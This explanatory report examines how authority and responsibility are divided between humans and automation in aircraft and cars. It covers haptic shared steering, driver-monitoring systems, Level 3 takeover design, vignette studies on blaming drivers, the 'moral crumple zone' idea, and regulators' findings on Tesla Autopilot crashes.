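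Many of the malfunctions behind the 20% figure may be minor, and the figure does not show how many would have ended badly without a pilot. Even so, it shows that automation depends on people to deal with its faults far more often than accident statistics suggest.

On the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the accident, a different crew met the same false sensor data and repeated nose-down commands. With an off-duty pilot also in the cockpit, they switched off the electric motors that move the tail and flew on to Jakarta. This shows that recovery was possible, but not that Boeing could count on it, since the next crew did not manage it.

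Plans to fly airliners with one pilot for some or all of a flight assume that automation can take over the missing pilot's work. *Tracing Pilots’ Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling* notes that smaller crews can leave the remaining pilot with more work, and that the additional automation brings its own complexity. In the paper's simulator test, each pilot apparently had to program the autopilot, answer the controller and watch the instruments alone, and most missed a climb towards another aircraft. The test had no two-pilot group, so it cannot show how often a second pilot would have caught the climb.

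Pritchett told the Volpe audience that good coordination between two pilots is "magic", by which she meant that researchers don't yet understand it. They would need to understand it before they could replace either pilot with a machine. Airlines could reasonably start by measuring how often the second pilot catches something that the first pilot and the automation both missed. A regulator who approved a single-pilot airliner without that figure would leave the captain fully responsible and not know how much of the captain's ability had depended on the second pilot.

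## How can a car detect a mismatch while driving, and shift authority?

A carmaker knows far less about its drivers than an airline knows about its pilots, and the same driver may be alert at the start of a trip and half asleep an hour later. Designers therefore cannot know in advance what a driver will be able to do. But a car can estimate the driver's ability during the trip and shift authority between the driver and the automation, either gradually, through forces on the steering wheel, or in steps, by switching modes.

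### Two parties on one steering wheel

In haptic (touch-based) shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the steering wheel, and the wheel's resulting position steers the car. *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) describes the automation's part as a virtual spring that pulls the wheel towards the angle the automation has calculated. The driver can feel the pull and go along with it or resist.

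The stiffness of the spring determines how hard it pulls for a given disagreement. Abbink and colleagues call this stiffness the level of haptic authority. At zero stiffness the driver steers alone, and if the spring is too stiff for the driver to overcome, the car steers itself. "Authority" here means strength of influence, not permission. A driver who is permitted to overrule the car can do so only while the spring is weak enough to overpower.

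Izadi, Bhardwaj and Ghasemi (2020), in *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm*, express the result as an equation. If the wheel is at rest and road forces are ignored, it becomes a weighted average:

wheel angle = (K_H × θ_H + K_A × θ_A) ÷ (K_H + K_A)

θ_H is the angle the driver intends and θ_A the angle the automation has calculated. K_H is the stiffness of the driver's arms and K_A that of the guidance.

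Suppose the motorway driver wants to turn the wheel 10° to get around the stationary truck. The automation has not detected the truck and keeps pulling the wheel towards 0°. The driver's stiffness is 0.2 newton metres (N·m, a unit of turning force) per degree. The numbers are invented.

| Guidance stiffness (N·m per degree) | Angle the wheel reaches | Force the driver needs to hold the wheel at 10° |
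|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10° | 0 N·m |
| 0.05 | 8° | 0.5 N·m |
| 0.2 | 5° | 2 N·m |
| 0.8 | 2° | 8 N·m |

The driver can regain influence by tensing their arms. In the third row, quadrupling the driver's stiffness to 0.8 would bring the wheel to 8°. Designers can also cap the guidance. *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) used a motor that could supply 70 N·m, but limited the guidance to 5 N·m so that drivers could always overrule it.

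If the driver steers left around a truck and the automation steers right around it with equal stiffness, the car goes straight into the truck. Izadi and colleagues simulated such a conflict, and the two commands cancelled out. They proposed that the automation reduce its stiffness when the two steer in opposite directions, but keep enough force for a safe manoeuvre. They assumed that the driver's intended angle and stiffness were known, but a real car would have to estimate them.

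### Benefits and conflicts

Guidance helps most when the driver and the automation are following the same path. In an experiment by Griffiths and Gillespie that Abbink and colleagues review, guidance improved lane following by at least 30% and reduced the demand on drivers' eyes by about 29%. But when obstacles stood in the middle of the automation's path, drivers with guidance worked harder and hit more of them than drivers steering alone.

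*Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) simulated a driver steering with haptic guidance. The car strayed at most 0.25 metres from its path when driver and guidance agreed, and at most 0.64 metres when a tense driver was in one kind of conflict with the guidance. In another kind of conflict, the errors were smaller than with no conflict, so disagreement does not always make steering worse.

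Designers can avoid some conflicts by changing the automation's target. One system from Abbink's laboratory switched its guidance to the neighbouring lane when the driver pushed towards it and the traffic allowed. The driver felt this as pushing the car over a small hill, which was lower when the turn signal was on. *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status* (Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama, 2015) found that switching the target lane made lane changes smooth while keeping the car better centred.

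Another system from the laboratory helped drivers avoid obstacles that appear suddenly. It lowered the wheel's stiffness around the angle that led into the obstacle, so the driver could easily steer to either side, and then helped them follow the side they had chosen. In a simulator, drivers crashed less often and responded at least a tenth of a second sooner than without guidance. Abbink and colleagues add that carmakers may not want to be responsible for choosing between hitting a pedestrian and driving into a ditch. Leaving that choice to the driver keeps authority and responsibility together, but a driver has little ability to choose well in a fraction of a second.

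Guidance can also vary in strength. Zwaan, Petermeijer and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control*, note that designers usually keep the stiffness constant. Abbink's laboratory tried raising the stiffness as the car approached the edge of its lane. Drivers kept to their lane better while steering less, although some still steered against the guidance.

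Most of these experiments compared guidance with manual driving and assumed that the automation was perfect. Abbink and colleagues expect that drivers who can feel what the automation is doing will notice its errors more easily and keep their skills, but they acknowledge that this is unproven. Some later evidence on skills comes from *Special issue on shared and cooperative control* (Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues, 2019), which describes a parking system by Wada that used haptic guidance to assist drivers and develop their skill at the same time.

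The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, surveyed owners of cars already on the road. According to its *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners whose cars let them adjust the steering without switching off the automation were 40–48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. These are self-reports, and more careful drivers may also have chosen those cars.

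### Changing modes in HAVEit

HAVEit, a European research project, built prototype cars and trucks around 2011 that had three driving modes. In the lowest, the driver did most of the driving with some assistance. In the middle mode, the automation managed the vehicle's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. In the highest, the automation did most of the driving.

The driver could choose any available mode, while the car could normally only suggest a change. It could change the division of control by itself in four situations:

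- If it was approaching conditions it could not handle, it moved control towards the driver.
- If it detected that the driver was drowsy or distracted, it also moved control towards the driver.
- If emergency braking was necessary and the driver could not react in time, it took more control.
- If the driver ignored a series of increasingly urgent requests to take over, it took more control.

Handing more of the driving to a drowsy person seems to do the opposite of what the consistency rule requires. The designers did it because the driver remained responsible for the car and so was not supposed to doze. The change may wake the driver, but if it doesn't, it gives more of the driving to the person least able to do it.

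As a safeguard, the project used interlocked transfers, in which the car gave up control only after clear signs that the driver had taken it. These signs were hands on the wheel, force on the wheel or a pedal, or pressing the button for a lower mode. Without any of them, the car carried out a minimum risk manoeuvre, bringing itself to a safe stop and staying there until the driver took over. Interlocking prevents the control deficit that arises when the car and the driver each leave the driving to the other. Drivers in the tests understood and accepted the transfers, but a hand on the wheel does not show that the driver has seen a hazard such as a truck.

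Baltzer, Altendorf and colleagues, in *Mediating the Interaction between Human and Automation during the Arbitration Processes*, developed the idea further by measuring how firmly the driver held the controls. A tight grip moved control towards the driver and a loose one moved it towards the car. On roads where full automation was available, letting go handed all the driving to the car. If a driver pressed the button for more control with their hands off the wheel, the car warned them and held back the change. Grip is a natural signal because people use more force when they want more influence. But frightened people also grip tightly, so a startled driver could receive most of the control when least prepared for it.

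The designers of HAVEit's prototype cars knowingly broke the consistency rule because the law required that drivers could override the automation, even in an emergency they could not handle. A driver can therefore cancel braking for a harmless shadow on the road, but a driver who wakes up in a panic and presses the accelerator can also cancel braking that would have prevented a crash.

### Estimating the driver's ability

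A car cannot measure ability directly, so it relies on signs of it. Sensors in the steering wheel detect touch or force, and cameras film the driver's face and eyes. *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (2025) used an infrared camera behind the wheel, taking 60 images a second, to calculate which way the face was turned, how far the eyes were open and where they were pointing. Software commonly sorts gaze into zones, as *SGAP-Gaze* (2026) explains, so that the car can distinguish a glance at a mirror from a glance at a phone. A simple drowsiness detector, such as the one in *Real-Time Sleepiness Detection for Driver State Monitoring System* (2025), sounds an alarm when the eyes stay closed longer than a set time.

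These signs show where a driver is looking but not what they have understood. According to *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (2026), stress, high workload and reduced readiness may have no distinctive visible sign. Heart activity and changes in the skin's electrical conductance can help reveal them, but measuring these requires sensors in addition to a camera.

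Even a driver's gaze has to be interpreted differently at different times. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, found that drivers checked the speedometer less often while the automation was driving and shifted their gaze more during handovers and takeovers. A monitor that only checked whether the driver's eyes were on the road would miss the drop in speedometer checks.

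The estimate matters more as automation improves. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which drivers looked at the centre of the road less and became more tired as the level of automation rose. The more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to be aware of critical information when it is needed.

### What cars do with the estimate

In the European Union, vehicles manufactured from 7 July 2024 must have a system that warns drowsy or inattentive drivers, according to *Driver-Net* (2025). A warning is meant to restore the driver's ability without changing who is in control.

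Level 2 cars can monitor the driver and slow down if the driver stays inattentive. IIHS rates their safeguards on whether they keep the driver's eyes on the road and hands on the wheel or ready to take it. Motor1 reports that after 20 seconds of inattention the car should give a third alert or begin an emergency slowdown, and that after 35 seconds it should be slowing down regardless of which alerts it has given. At 120 km/h, a car travels more than a kilometre in 35 seconds.

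None of the 14 systems that IIHS rated in March 2024 met all its requirements for monitoring the driver. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that Ford's came close to meeting them but did not detect when the driver's hands were busy with something else. BMW's did not react when testers covered the camera or the driver's face, and Mercedes-Benz's had no driver-monitoring camera.

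Drivers also learn what the monitor responds to. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes drivers using Tesla's Autopilot who learned the timing of the attention reminders. Some kept doing distracting activities and made a quick movement whenever they needed to stop an alert. As a result, the signs the car measured became less and less reliable as indicators of the drivers' ability.

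Most of the 2025 evidence from cars on the road comes from owners' own reports. Subaru owners told IIHS that the company's camera monitor makes them safer drivers, and some had received warnings while looking at the navigation system or adjusting the radio (Awan, 2025, *IIHS study finds Subaru owners say driver monitoring system makes them safer*). In another survey, *Evaluating Driver Perceptions of Integrated Safety Monitoring Systems* (2025), respondents tended to overestimate how automated their cars were. Drivers who mistake a Level 2 car for a Level 3 car may believe they no longer need to watch the road. Neither survey measured how often monitors misclassify inattentive drivers as attentive.

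IIHS also studied BMW and Nissan vehicles and found that partial automation added no safety benefit beyond that of crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. Emergency braking does not depend on keeping the driver attentive, because the car brakes when the driver reacts too late.

### Letting the car act when the driver cannot

Inagaki and Sheridan used probabilities to argue that a car should sometimes take over without permission from the driver. Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes hard and the driver does not respond. The car can either sound a warning or brake by itself. The chance that a warning prevents the crash is:

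P(car detects the danger) × P(car detects that the driver is not braking) × P(driver responds properly to the warning)

Automatic braking doesn't depend on the last factor. If the three probabilities are 95%, 99% and 70%, a warning prevents about 66% of these crashes and automatic braking about 94%.

The two designs also make the same number of mistakes when there is no danger, but needless braking can cause a rear-end collision, while a needless warning is just annoying. Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge this risk, but their formulas leave out how rare real emergencies are, and that rarity makes the risk larger. Suppose the car mistakes safety for danger in one check out of 100, and real danger is present in one check out of 10,000. It would brake needlessly about 100 times for every real emergency. The argument for automatic braking therefore works only if false detections are extremely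 rare. The car can reduce them by waiting for more information, and a system that brakes can wait longer than one that has to leave the driver time to react.

Their second case is a driver who starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up behind. Hard protection, which blocks the manoeuvre, prevents the most crashes if the car has judged the situation correctly. However, in simulator experiments by Inagaki and colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, even though the simulated computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but are reluctant to accept one that stops them doing what they want.

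The opposing view is that the human must keep final authority. Billings took this position for cockpits, and Abbink and colleagues include it in their guidelines for shared control. The main reason, as with soft limits in aircraft, is that the machine may be wrong and the human may know it. People who are responsible for the result also need a way to correct it.

Inagaki and Sheridan argue that final authority only helps a person who can use it in time. This is convincing for the last second before a crash, when a late driver has no better option. The argument is weaker with five seconds left, when the driver may see that the "obstacle" is a plastic bag. Soft protection is a compromise that lets the driver correct the car, but it won't stop a driver who has not seen the other vehicle and pushes harder.

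### The trouble with Level 3

Inagaki and Sheridan later applied similar reasoning to the definition of Level 3 in the 2016 version of the SAE standard. Under that definition, the car asks the driver to take over, and its automation switches off after an appropriate time. If the driver gets ten seconds' notice, a car at 120 km/h travels 333 metres before the automation switches off. If the driver has not responded by then, neither the driver nor the automation is controlling the car.

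They compared this with other ways to design the request. In the example below, which uses invented values, a successful takeover by the driver is worth 10, a safe fallback by the car 5, and a car that nobody controls −100. Ninety per cent of drivers take over, 6% would decline if they could, and 4% do not respond.

| What the car does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Switches off after the time limit | 0.90 × 10 − 0.10 × 100 = −1 |
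| Switches off after the time limit unless the driver declines | 0.90 × 10 + 0.06 × 5 − 0.04 × 100 = 5.3 |
| Continues until the driver has taken over, stopping if necessary | 0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × 5 = 9.5 |

A fourth design, in which the car switches off almost immediately, is worse than the other three because fewer drivers can take over in time. Inagaki and Sheridan showed that this ranking holds in general. They concluded that either Level 3 should include a fallback by the car or a new level should be added above it.

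The ranking follows almost directly from the assumption that a car stopping by itself is better than a car with nobody in control, so the proof is useful mainly for showing what the definition left out. The proof also assumes that drivers respond just as often when they know the car will stop anyway. Some might not, but in this example the third design would still be worth 5 if nobody responded.

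A more serious difficulty is that the car may be requesting help because a sensor has failed, and without that sensor it may not be able to stop safely. Critics also point out that a Level 3 car that could always reach a safe stop without the driver would in effect be a Level 4 car. Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish the two by whether the car relies on the driver to respond. Their Level 3 car does, and stops on its own only as a backup, while a Level 4 car does not need a response.

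### How the UN regulations divide the driving

UN vehicle regulations, which many countries use when approving new models, have separate rules for these two kinds of automation. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3, so the driver only has to be available to take over on request. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre. This design is close to the one that Inagaki and Sheridan recommended and that HAVEit had used.

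Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which are Level 2, so the driver must supervise throughout. The motorway driver still has the duty to notice the stationary truck. The car must monitor whether the driver is engaged and escalate its warnings if not. This monitoring can detect whether the driver's eyes are on the road, but not whether the driver has realised the truck isn't moving.

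## Do people blame operators who could not have prevented the harm?

Under the consistency rule, the less able a driver was to prevent a crash, the less responsible the driver is for it. Researchers have tested whether people judge crashes this way, mostly by having participants read short written stories, called vignettes, and rate the people and machines in them.

### Drivers with little time to react

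Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked 250 people with driving licences about a car that had driven itself without trouble for a long time. The car then met a situation it could not handle and prompted the driver to take over immediately, but the driver failed to do so and the car crashed. In one version the driver had been watching the road closely. In the other four the driver had been choosing a podcast, reading the news, thinking about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

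Each participant read one version and rated, from 0 to 100, how aware the driver would be of the situation, whether the driver could take control successfully, and how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer each were. Twelve people failed the attention checks, which left 238.

Participants saw that distraction makes taking over harder. Their ratings of the driver's ability, estimated from the regression, were about 75 for an attentive driver and about 40 for a distracted one. But each additional point of ability went with only 0.07 more points of responsibility for the driver, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Nor did participants shift responsibility to the car or its manufacturer when they thought the driver less able. In the regression, responsibility ratings were about 65 points lower for the car than for the driver, and about 56 points lower for the manufacturer.

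Distraction complicates the result because it lowers a driver's ability and also breaches the driver's duty. A driver who decides to read the news causes their own inability, so blaming them for it is compatible with the consistency rule. The daydreamers are a fairer test, since nobody decides to let their mind wander, but participants held them about as responsible as drivers who chose to do something else. Participants also rated the attentive driver, who had done everything the manual asks, as far more responsible than the car or its maker.

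The full title describes crashes that drivers "cannot reasonably avoid", but participants did not think the drivers were helpless, since they rated even distracted drivers' ability at about 40. The experiment therefore shows that people don't reduce a driver's responsibility in line with the driver's ability, but not that they blame drivers they believe are powerless.

Many participants explained their ratings by saying that the driver had chosen to use such a car and should have known from the manual that it needed supervision. They based blame on the duty assigned to the driver beforehand, without asking whether anyone could fulfil it. Few mentioned human limits such as slow reactions, and those who did held the driver less responsible. Of the 250 participants, 201 had never or only rarely driven a partially automated car.

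In earlier studies that Beckers and colleagues review, participants shifted responsibility to the vehicle or its maker when the person inside had no pedals, steering wheel or override switch. Participants seem to care much more about whether the driver had the authority to take over than about whether the driver could have done so in time.

### When the driver and the car both fail

Awad, Levine et al. (2020) ran five studies about cars with a main driver and a backup driver whose job is to correct the main driver. Either could be a person or a machine. In a "bad intervention", the main driver is on a safe course and the backup swerves into a pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the main driver heads for a pedestrian and the backup does nothing. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the pedestrian's death.

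After a bad intervention, participants rated the driver who had made the mistake about 60 points higher than the other driver, and whether that driver was a person or a machine made little difference. After a missed intervention, when both were at fault, they rated the person higher than the machine. The table shows average ratings for missed interventions in the second study, which had 779 participants, as reported in an earlier version of the article, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*.

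| Who drives | Person in the car | Car or its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone, in an ordinary car | 76 | 36 |
| Person, with the machine as backup | 73 | 49 |
| Machine, with the person as backup | 70 | 60 |
| Machine alone | 33 | 76 |

The person's rating hardly falls as the machine takes over the driving, then drops sharply when the person has no role left. Even then it is 33 on a 100-point scale, so participants put some blame on a passenger who could do nothing. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may see passengers as accepting some responsibility by getting in. However, the maker of an ordinary car, which had also done nothing wrong, scored 36, so some of this may come from how people use the scale.

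The gap between person and machine arises mainly because people judge the machine less harshly when its backup is a person. In the first study, with 786 participants, a machine that missed the pedestrian was rated 68 if its backup was another machine but 57 if its backup was a person. The person's rating was between 73 and 78 whether the other driver was a person or a machine. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports a different pattern in a workplace setting, where participants held a person more responsible for a bad moral outcome when the person's teammate was an AI than when the teammate was human.

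The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. It was about 17 points in each of the first two studies and 11 in the fourth, which described the crash in a realistic newspaper article. In the fifth, which used a similar article and a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap was 2.6 points, with both the person and the machine rated between 65 and 70. The third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, found a gap of 3.6 points in the published analysis and no significant gap in the 2018 version.

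Awad and Levine conclude that juries may be too lenient with carmakers when driver and car both fail, and that federal safety rules may be needed to make up for this. A gap of 2.6 points is not a strong reason to worry about juries, though one of 17 points would be. The vignettes also leave out how long the backup had to react, so they test how people judge a driver who should have stepped in, not one who had no time to.

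### Studies that find more blame for the machine

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about a driver at a junction with poor visibility as another car approached with right of way. An AI assistant either warned the driver or was switched off. When the assistant was on and the cars crashed, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible and the assistant 47 points more responsible than when it was off, on a 200-point scale. They still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the assistant.

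The consistency rule suggests that a warned driver should be rated more responsible, because the warning gives the driver information that helps avoid the crash. But people seem to divide responsibility among whoever took part. In a follow-up with 194 participants, the warning came from a device without AI, and the device's rating did not rise. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with AI but not with ordinary tools. The evidence for this is clearer for the device than for the driver, whose rating still fell by 17 points, though the drop was not significant in their regression.

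Several other studies have found that people are harsher on machines than on humans. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* reports two experiments in which participants judged human drivers' choices in road dilemmas more leniently than autonomous vehicles' choices. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), a survey of fire service staff, cites research in which people held manufacturers and the government more responsible when an autonomous vehicle caused a crash than when a human driver did.

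These results can be compatible with Awad and Levine's, because an autonomous vehicle drives alone, and in their table the machine also scores highest when it drives alone. The results may also depend on how researchers ask the question, since comparing a human driver's crash with a machine's crash differs from dividing blame between a human and a machine in the same car. *The Double Standard of Ownership* raises the possibility that people who rate two parties together compare them, while people who rate only one may put all the blame on it.

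The ambulance survey also cites a study by Zhai and colleagues in which people held humans less responsible as automation increased, partly because they thought the humans had less control. This appears to contradict Beckers and colleagues, but Zhai and colleagues compared levels of automation, whereas Beckers and colleagues compared drivers of the same car in different states of attention. People may take into account what a car lets its driver do but overlook how supervising the car affects the driver.

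### Blame, cause and payment

Blaming someone, thinking that they caused the harm and expecting them to pay are different judgements. A person can cause a crash, or a company can owe compensation for one, without deserving blame. Beckers and colleagues asked participants only how "responsible" each party was. They meant the word to cover legal, causal and moral responsibility at once, but participants may have understood it in different senses.

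People gave much the same answers when researchers asked about blame and cause separately. Awad and colleagues found no significant difference between the two and combined them. Longin and colleagues found the same pattern for blame, causal influence and responsibility. People may be making one overall judgement and using it to answer each question.

People seem to judge compensation differently from blame. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a study in which participants thought victims deserved more compensation if automation had caused a crash than if a human had caused an equally severe one. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more. People may therefore blame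 a driver and still think that the carmaker should pay.

Nguyen and colleagues studied what happens when people blame something that cannot pay. They taught 199 Americans some of the legal tests for fault and gave each of them two cases in which generative AI had harmed someone. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company providing the AI, its user and the AI itself. Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the checks in both cases, 69 gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

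In 71 of the 97 answers that had assigned the AI some blame, part of its share went to the user or the victim the second time. Much of this was rescaling, in which everyone else's share grew in proportion, but in 26 of 95 answers the user's or the victim's share grew more than proportionally. One participant first gave the company 40%, the user 35%, the AI 15% and the victim 10%. The second time, they gave the company 30%, the user 45% and the victim 25%. If the loss was $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's share, the victim would receive $75,000, compared with $90,000 if the company had taken on the AI's share.

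Ability played some part in these judgements. Before dividing the fault, participants answered yes or no to whether each party had an obligation to prevent the harm and whether it had the capacity to do so. When two parties had both caused the harm unintentionally, the one with more yes answers received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% if the shares of fault had been shuffled at random. The comparison combines obligation with capacity, so it cannot show how much capacity alone mattered. It suggests, though, that people may give more weight to ability after learning a legal standard of care.

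### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that when a highly automated system fails, people can misattribute responsibility to the nearest human, who had limited control. She compared this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the person absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology.

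One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, and the operators, thinking there was too much water, shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers reported human error. Elish points out that plant managers had ignored repeated problems with the filter whose blockage began the accident, and that designers had given the operators misleading instruments.

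In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the computers no longer protected the aircraft from stalling. One pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. At extreme angles, the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the correct response, but each time a pilot did so, the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. French investigators listed the frozen sensors, the feedback to the crew and their training among the causes, but US news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

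Elish also blames the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then fails, the certification rules have no category for a failure between pilot and machine, so only the pilot can be at fault.

Her third main case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own safety features were disabled while Uber's system was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

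Elish acknowledges that blame does not always go to the operator. In the 1980s, software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. By the time they reported the overdoses, inquiries had found the maker at fault. The technicians also had no sign that anything was wrong, except that patients felt pain. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form soon after a highly publicised accident.

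She chose these cases to explain an idea, so they cannot show how often it applies. The 737 MAX crashes fit it only partly, since investigators disagreed about whether the Ethiopian crew had contributed to their crash.

### Do the experiments support her?

Beckers and colleagues' results support her most directly, because participants recognised that the driver's ability had fallen but did not adjust responsibility. Awad and Levine's results also fit, since people excuse a machine more when a human shares control, but the small gap in the national sample suggests that this effect may be weak. Nguyen and colleagues found something similar in 16 of 95 answers, where the user's share grew by more than simple rescaling would produce.

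The studies that found harsher judgements of machines limit the idea more than they contradict it. When the machine acts alone or is the only one to make a mistake, people blame it or its maker, much as newspapers did with the Therac-25. The evidence suggests that people are most likely to blame operators who had a duty to intervene and some means of doing so, as drivers of Level 2 cars do.

None of these experiments tests Elish's argument about the media. Awad and Levine made their vignettes look like newspaper articles, but they did not compare articles that emphasised the driver with articles that emphasised the design. Researchers could test it with the Air France crash by telling only half of the participants that Airbus was already replacing the sensors.

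High blame ratings are not enough to show a moral crumple zone, because a driver who had ten seconds to brake and didn't may deserve a high rating. To show that people misattribute responsibility, researchers need to compare the ratings with an independent estimate of what the driver could have done, such as one based on takeover times from a simulator.

### Juries, investigators and employers

Vignettes let researchers change one fact and keep everything else the same, which is impossible with real crashes. They are good for finding out whether a fact such as distraction affects people's judgements, and in which direction, but they don't reliably predict how much blame a particular driver will get, as the range from 17 points to 2.6 in Awad and Levine's studies shows.

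Jurors hear experts, argue with each other and follow a judge's instructions. They also decide facts that a vignette states, such as whether the driver was daydreaming. Nguyen and colleagues came closer to a trial by teaching mock jurors legal tests, but the jurors decided alone and online. Awad and Levine note that answers about hypothetical cases differ from real life mainly when people predict their own behaviour, and less clearly when they judge others. This gives some support to vignette studies, but a juror who has met the victim's family may still judge differently. Actual verdicts are better evidence of how juries divide fault.

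Accident investigators are less like these participants. They have technical training, recorded data and months to work, and their job is usually to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. The investigators of Qantas flight 72, for example, did not fault the crew. But training does not remove the tendency Elish describes. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island identified systemic problems but still wrote that, without the human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident.

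There is even less evidence about employers, with only the answers of five people at the cheese factory. Unlike a participant in an online study, a manager who bought a faulty system may have an interest in blaming the person who was using it, so researchers would learn more from disciplinary records than from vignettes.

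## What did safety regulators find about Tesla's Autopilot and its drivers?

US safety investigators have examined hundreds of real crashes in which a Tesla was steering itself. They used data the cars recorded, and they looked at Tesla's design choices as well as the drivers' behaviour.

Autopilot is Tesla's name for two features working at once. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and slows down for the vehicle in front, while Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. Tesla classes Autopilot as Level 2, so the driver must supervise it. Tesla's later system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, uses cameras to plan a path that accounts for traffic signals, other vehicles and pedestrians. It leaves the driver with less to do than Autopilot does, but despite its name, the driver must still supervise it constantly.

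Two federal agencies have investigated these systems. The NTSB looks for the causes of accidents and can only make recommendations. NHTSA looks for safety defects and can press a manufacturer to recall its cars.

### Three fatal crashes

On 7 May 2016, a truck turned across the path of a Model S near Williston, Florida. The car's driver had set Autopilot to 74 mph and had his hands on the wheel for 25 of the 37 minutes' worth of seconds it was on, EHS Today (2017) reported. Neither he nor the car braked. The NTSB concluded in *Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards* (2017) that the probable cause of the crash was the truck driver's failure to yield, together with the car driver's "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It added that Autopilot's design had permitted this overreliance by letting a driver disengage for long periods and use the system in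 ways that Tesla's guidance ruled out.

NHTSA investigated the same crash and did not seek a recall. It blamed the driver's inattention, according to CCJ's *Reliance on autonomous systems the cause of fatal Tesla crash with tractor-trailer* (2017). The two agencies largely agreed about what the driver had done, but the NTSB also asked why the car's design had allowed this for so long. Its chairman said the system gave drivers "far too much leeway", and the board recommended tighter limits on how people could use such systems. Two years later, Tesla had not responded to the recommendation, according to Fortune (2019).

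On 23 March 2018, a Model X in Mountain View, California, had been on Autopilot for almost 19 minutes when it steered into the area between two diverging lanes and hit a barrier. The car did not brake, and it detected no hands on the wheel in the last seconds. The NTSB concluded that the crash happened because Autopilot's limitations led it to steer there and because the driver, who was distracted and relied too much on the system, did not respond. He had probably been playing a game on his phone. The board also criticised the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver, as ISHN reports.

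Tesla said that "the only way for this accident to have occurred" was that the driver was not paying attention. According to The Nation's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*, the car had steered towards the same spot a few days earlier, and the driver had corrected it. He had also told relatives that this had happened there several times before. Of the three cases, this is the strongest for blaming the driver, because he knew about the fault and had shown that he could deal with it. It is also the one in which the car did most to cause the crash, because it steered out of a safe path.

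The third crash, described in NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020), resembled the first. At 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, a Model 3 hit a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. The driver had switched Autopilot on about ten seconds earlier, and for most of that time the car did not detect his hands on the wheel. Neither he nor the car took evasive action. Electrek (2020) reported that the NTSB held the truck driver at fault and called Autopilot a contributing factor. The NTSB also cited the car driver's overreliance and Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for.

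This driver had been supervising for only ten seconds, so his inattention can't be put down to the common explanation that people get bored after supervising for a long time. He seems to have trusted the car from the moment he switched on Autopilot, and a monitoring system that waits for attention to fade would do little for such a driver.

### Drivers with their hands on the wheel

In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation into 11 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. By June 2022 it had enough evidence to widen the inquiry. In the crashes with video, drivers should have been able to see the emergency vehicles an average of about eight seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2022). On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact.

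Many of the drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but still did nothing, so passing the car's check had not made them ready to act.

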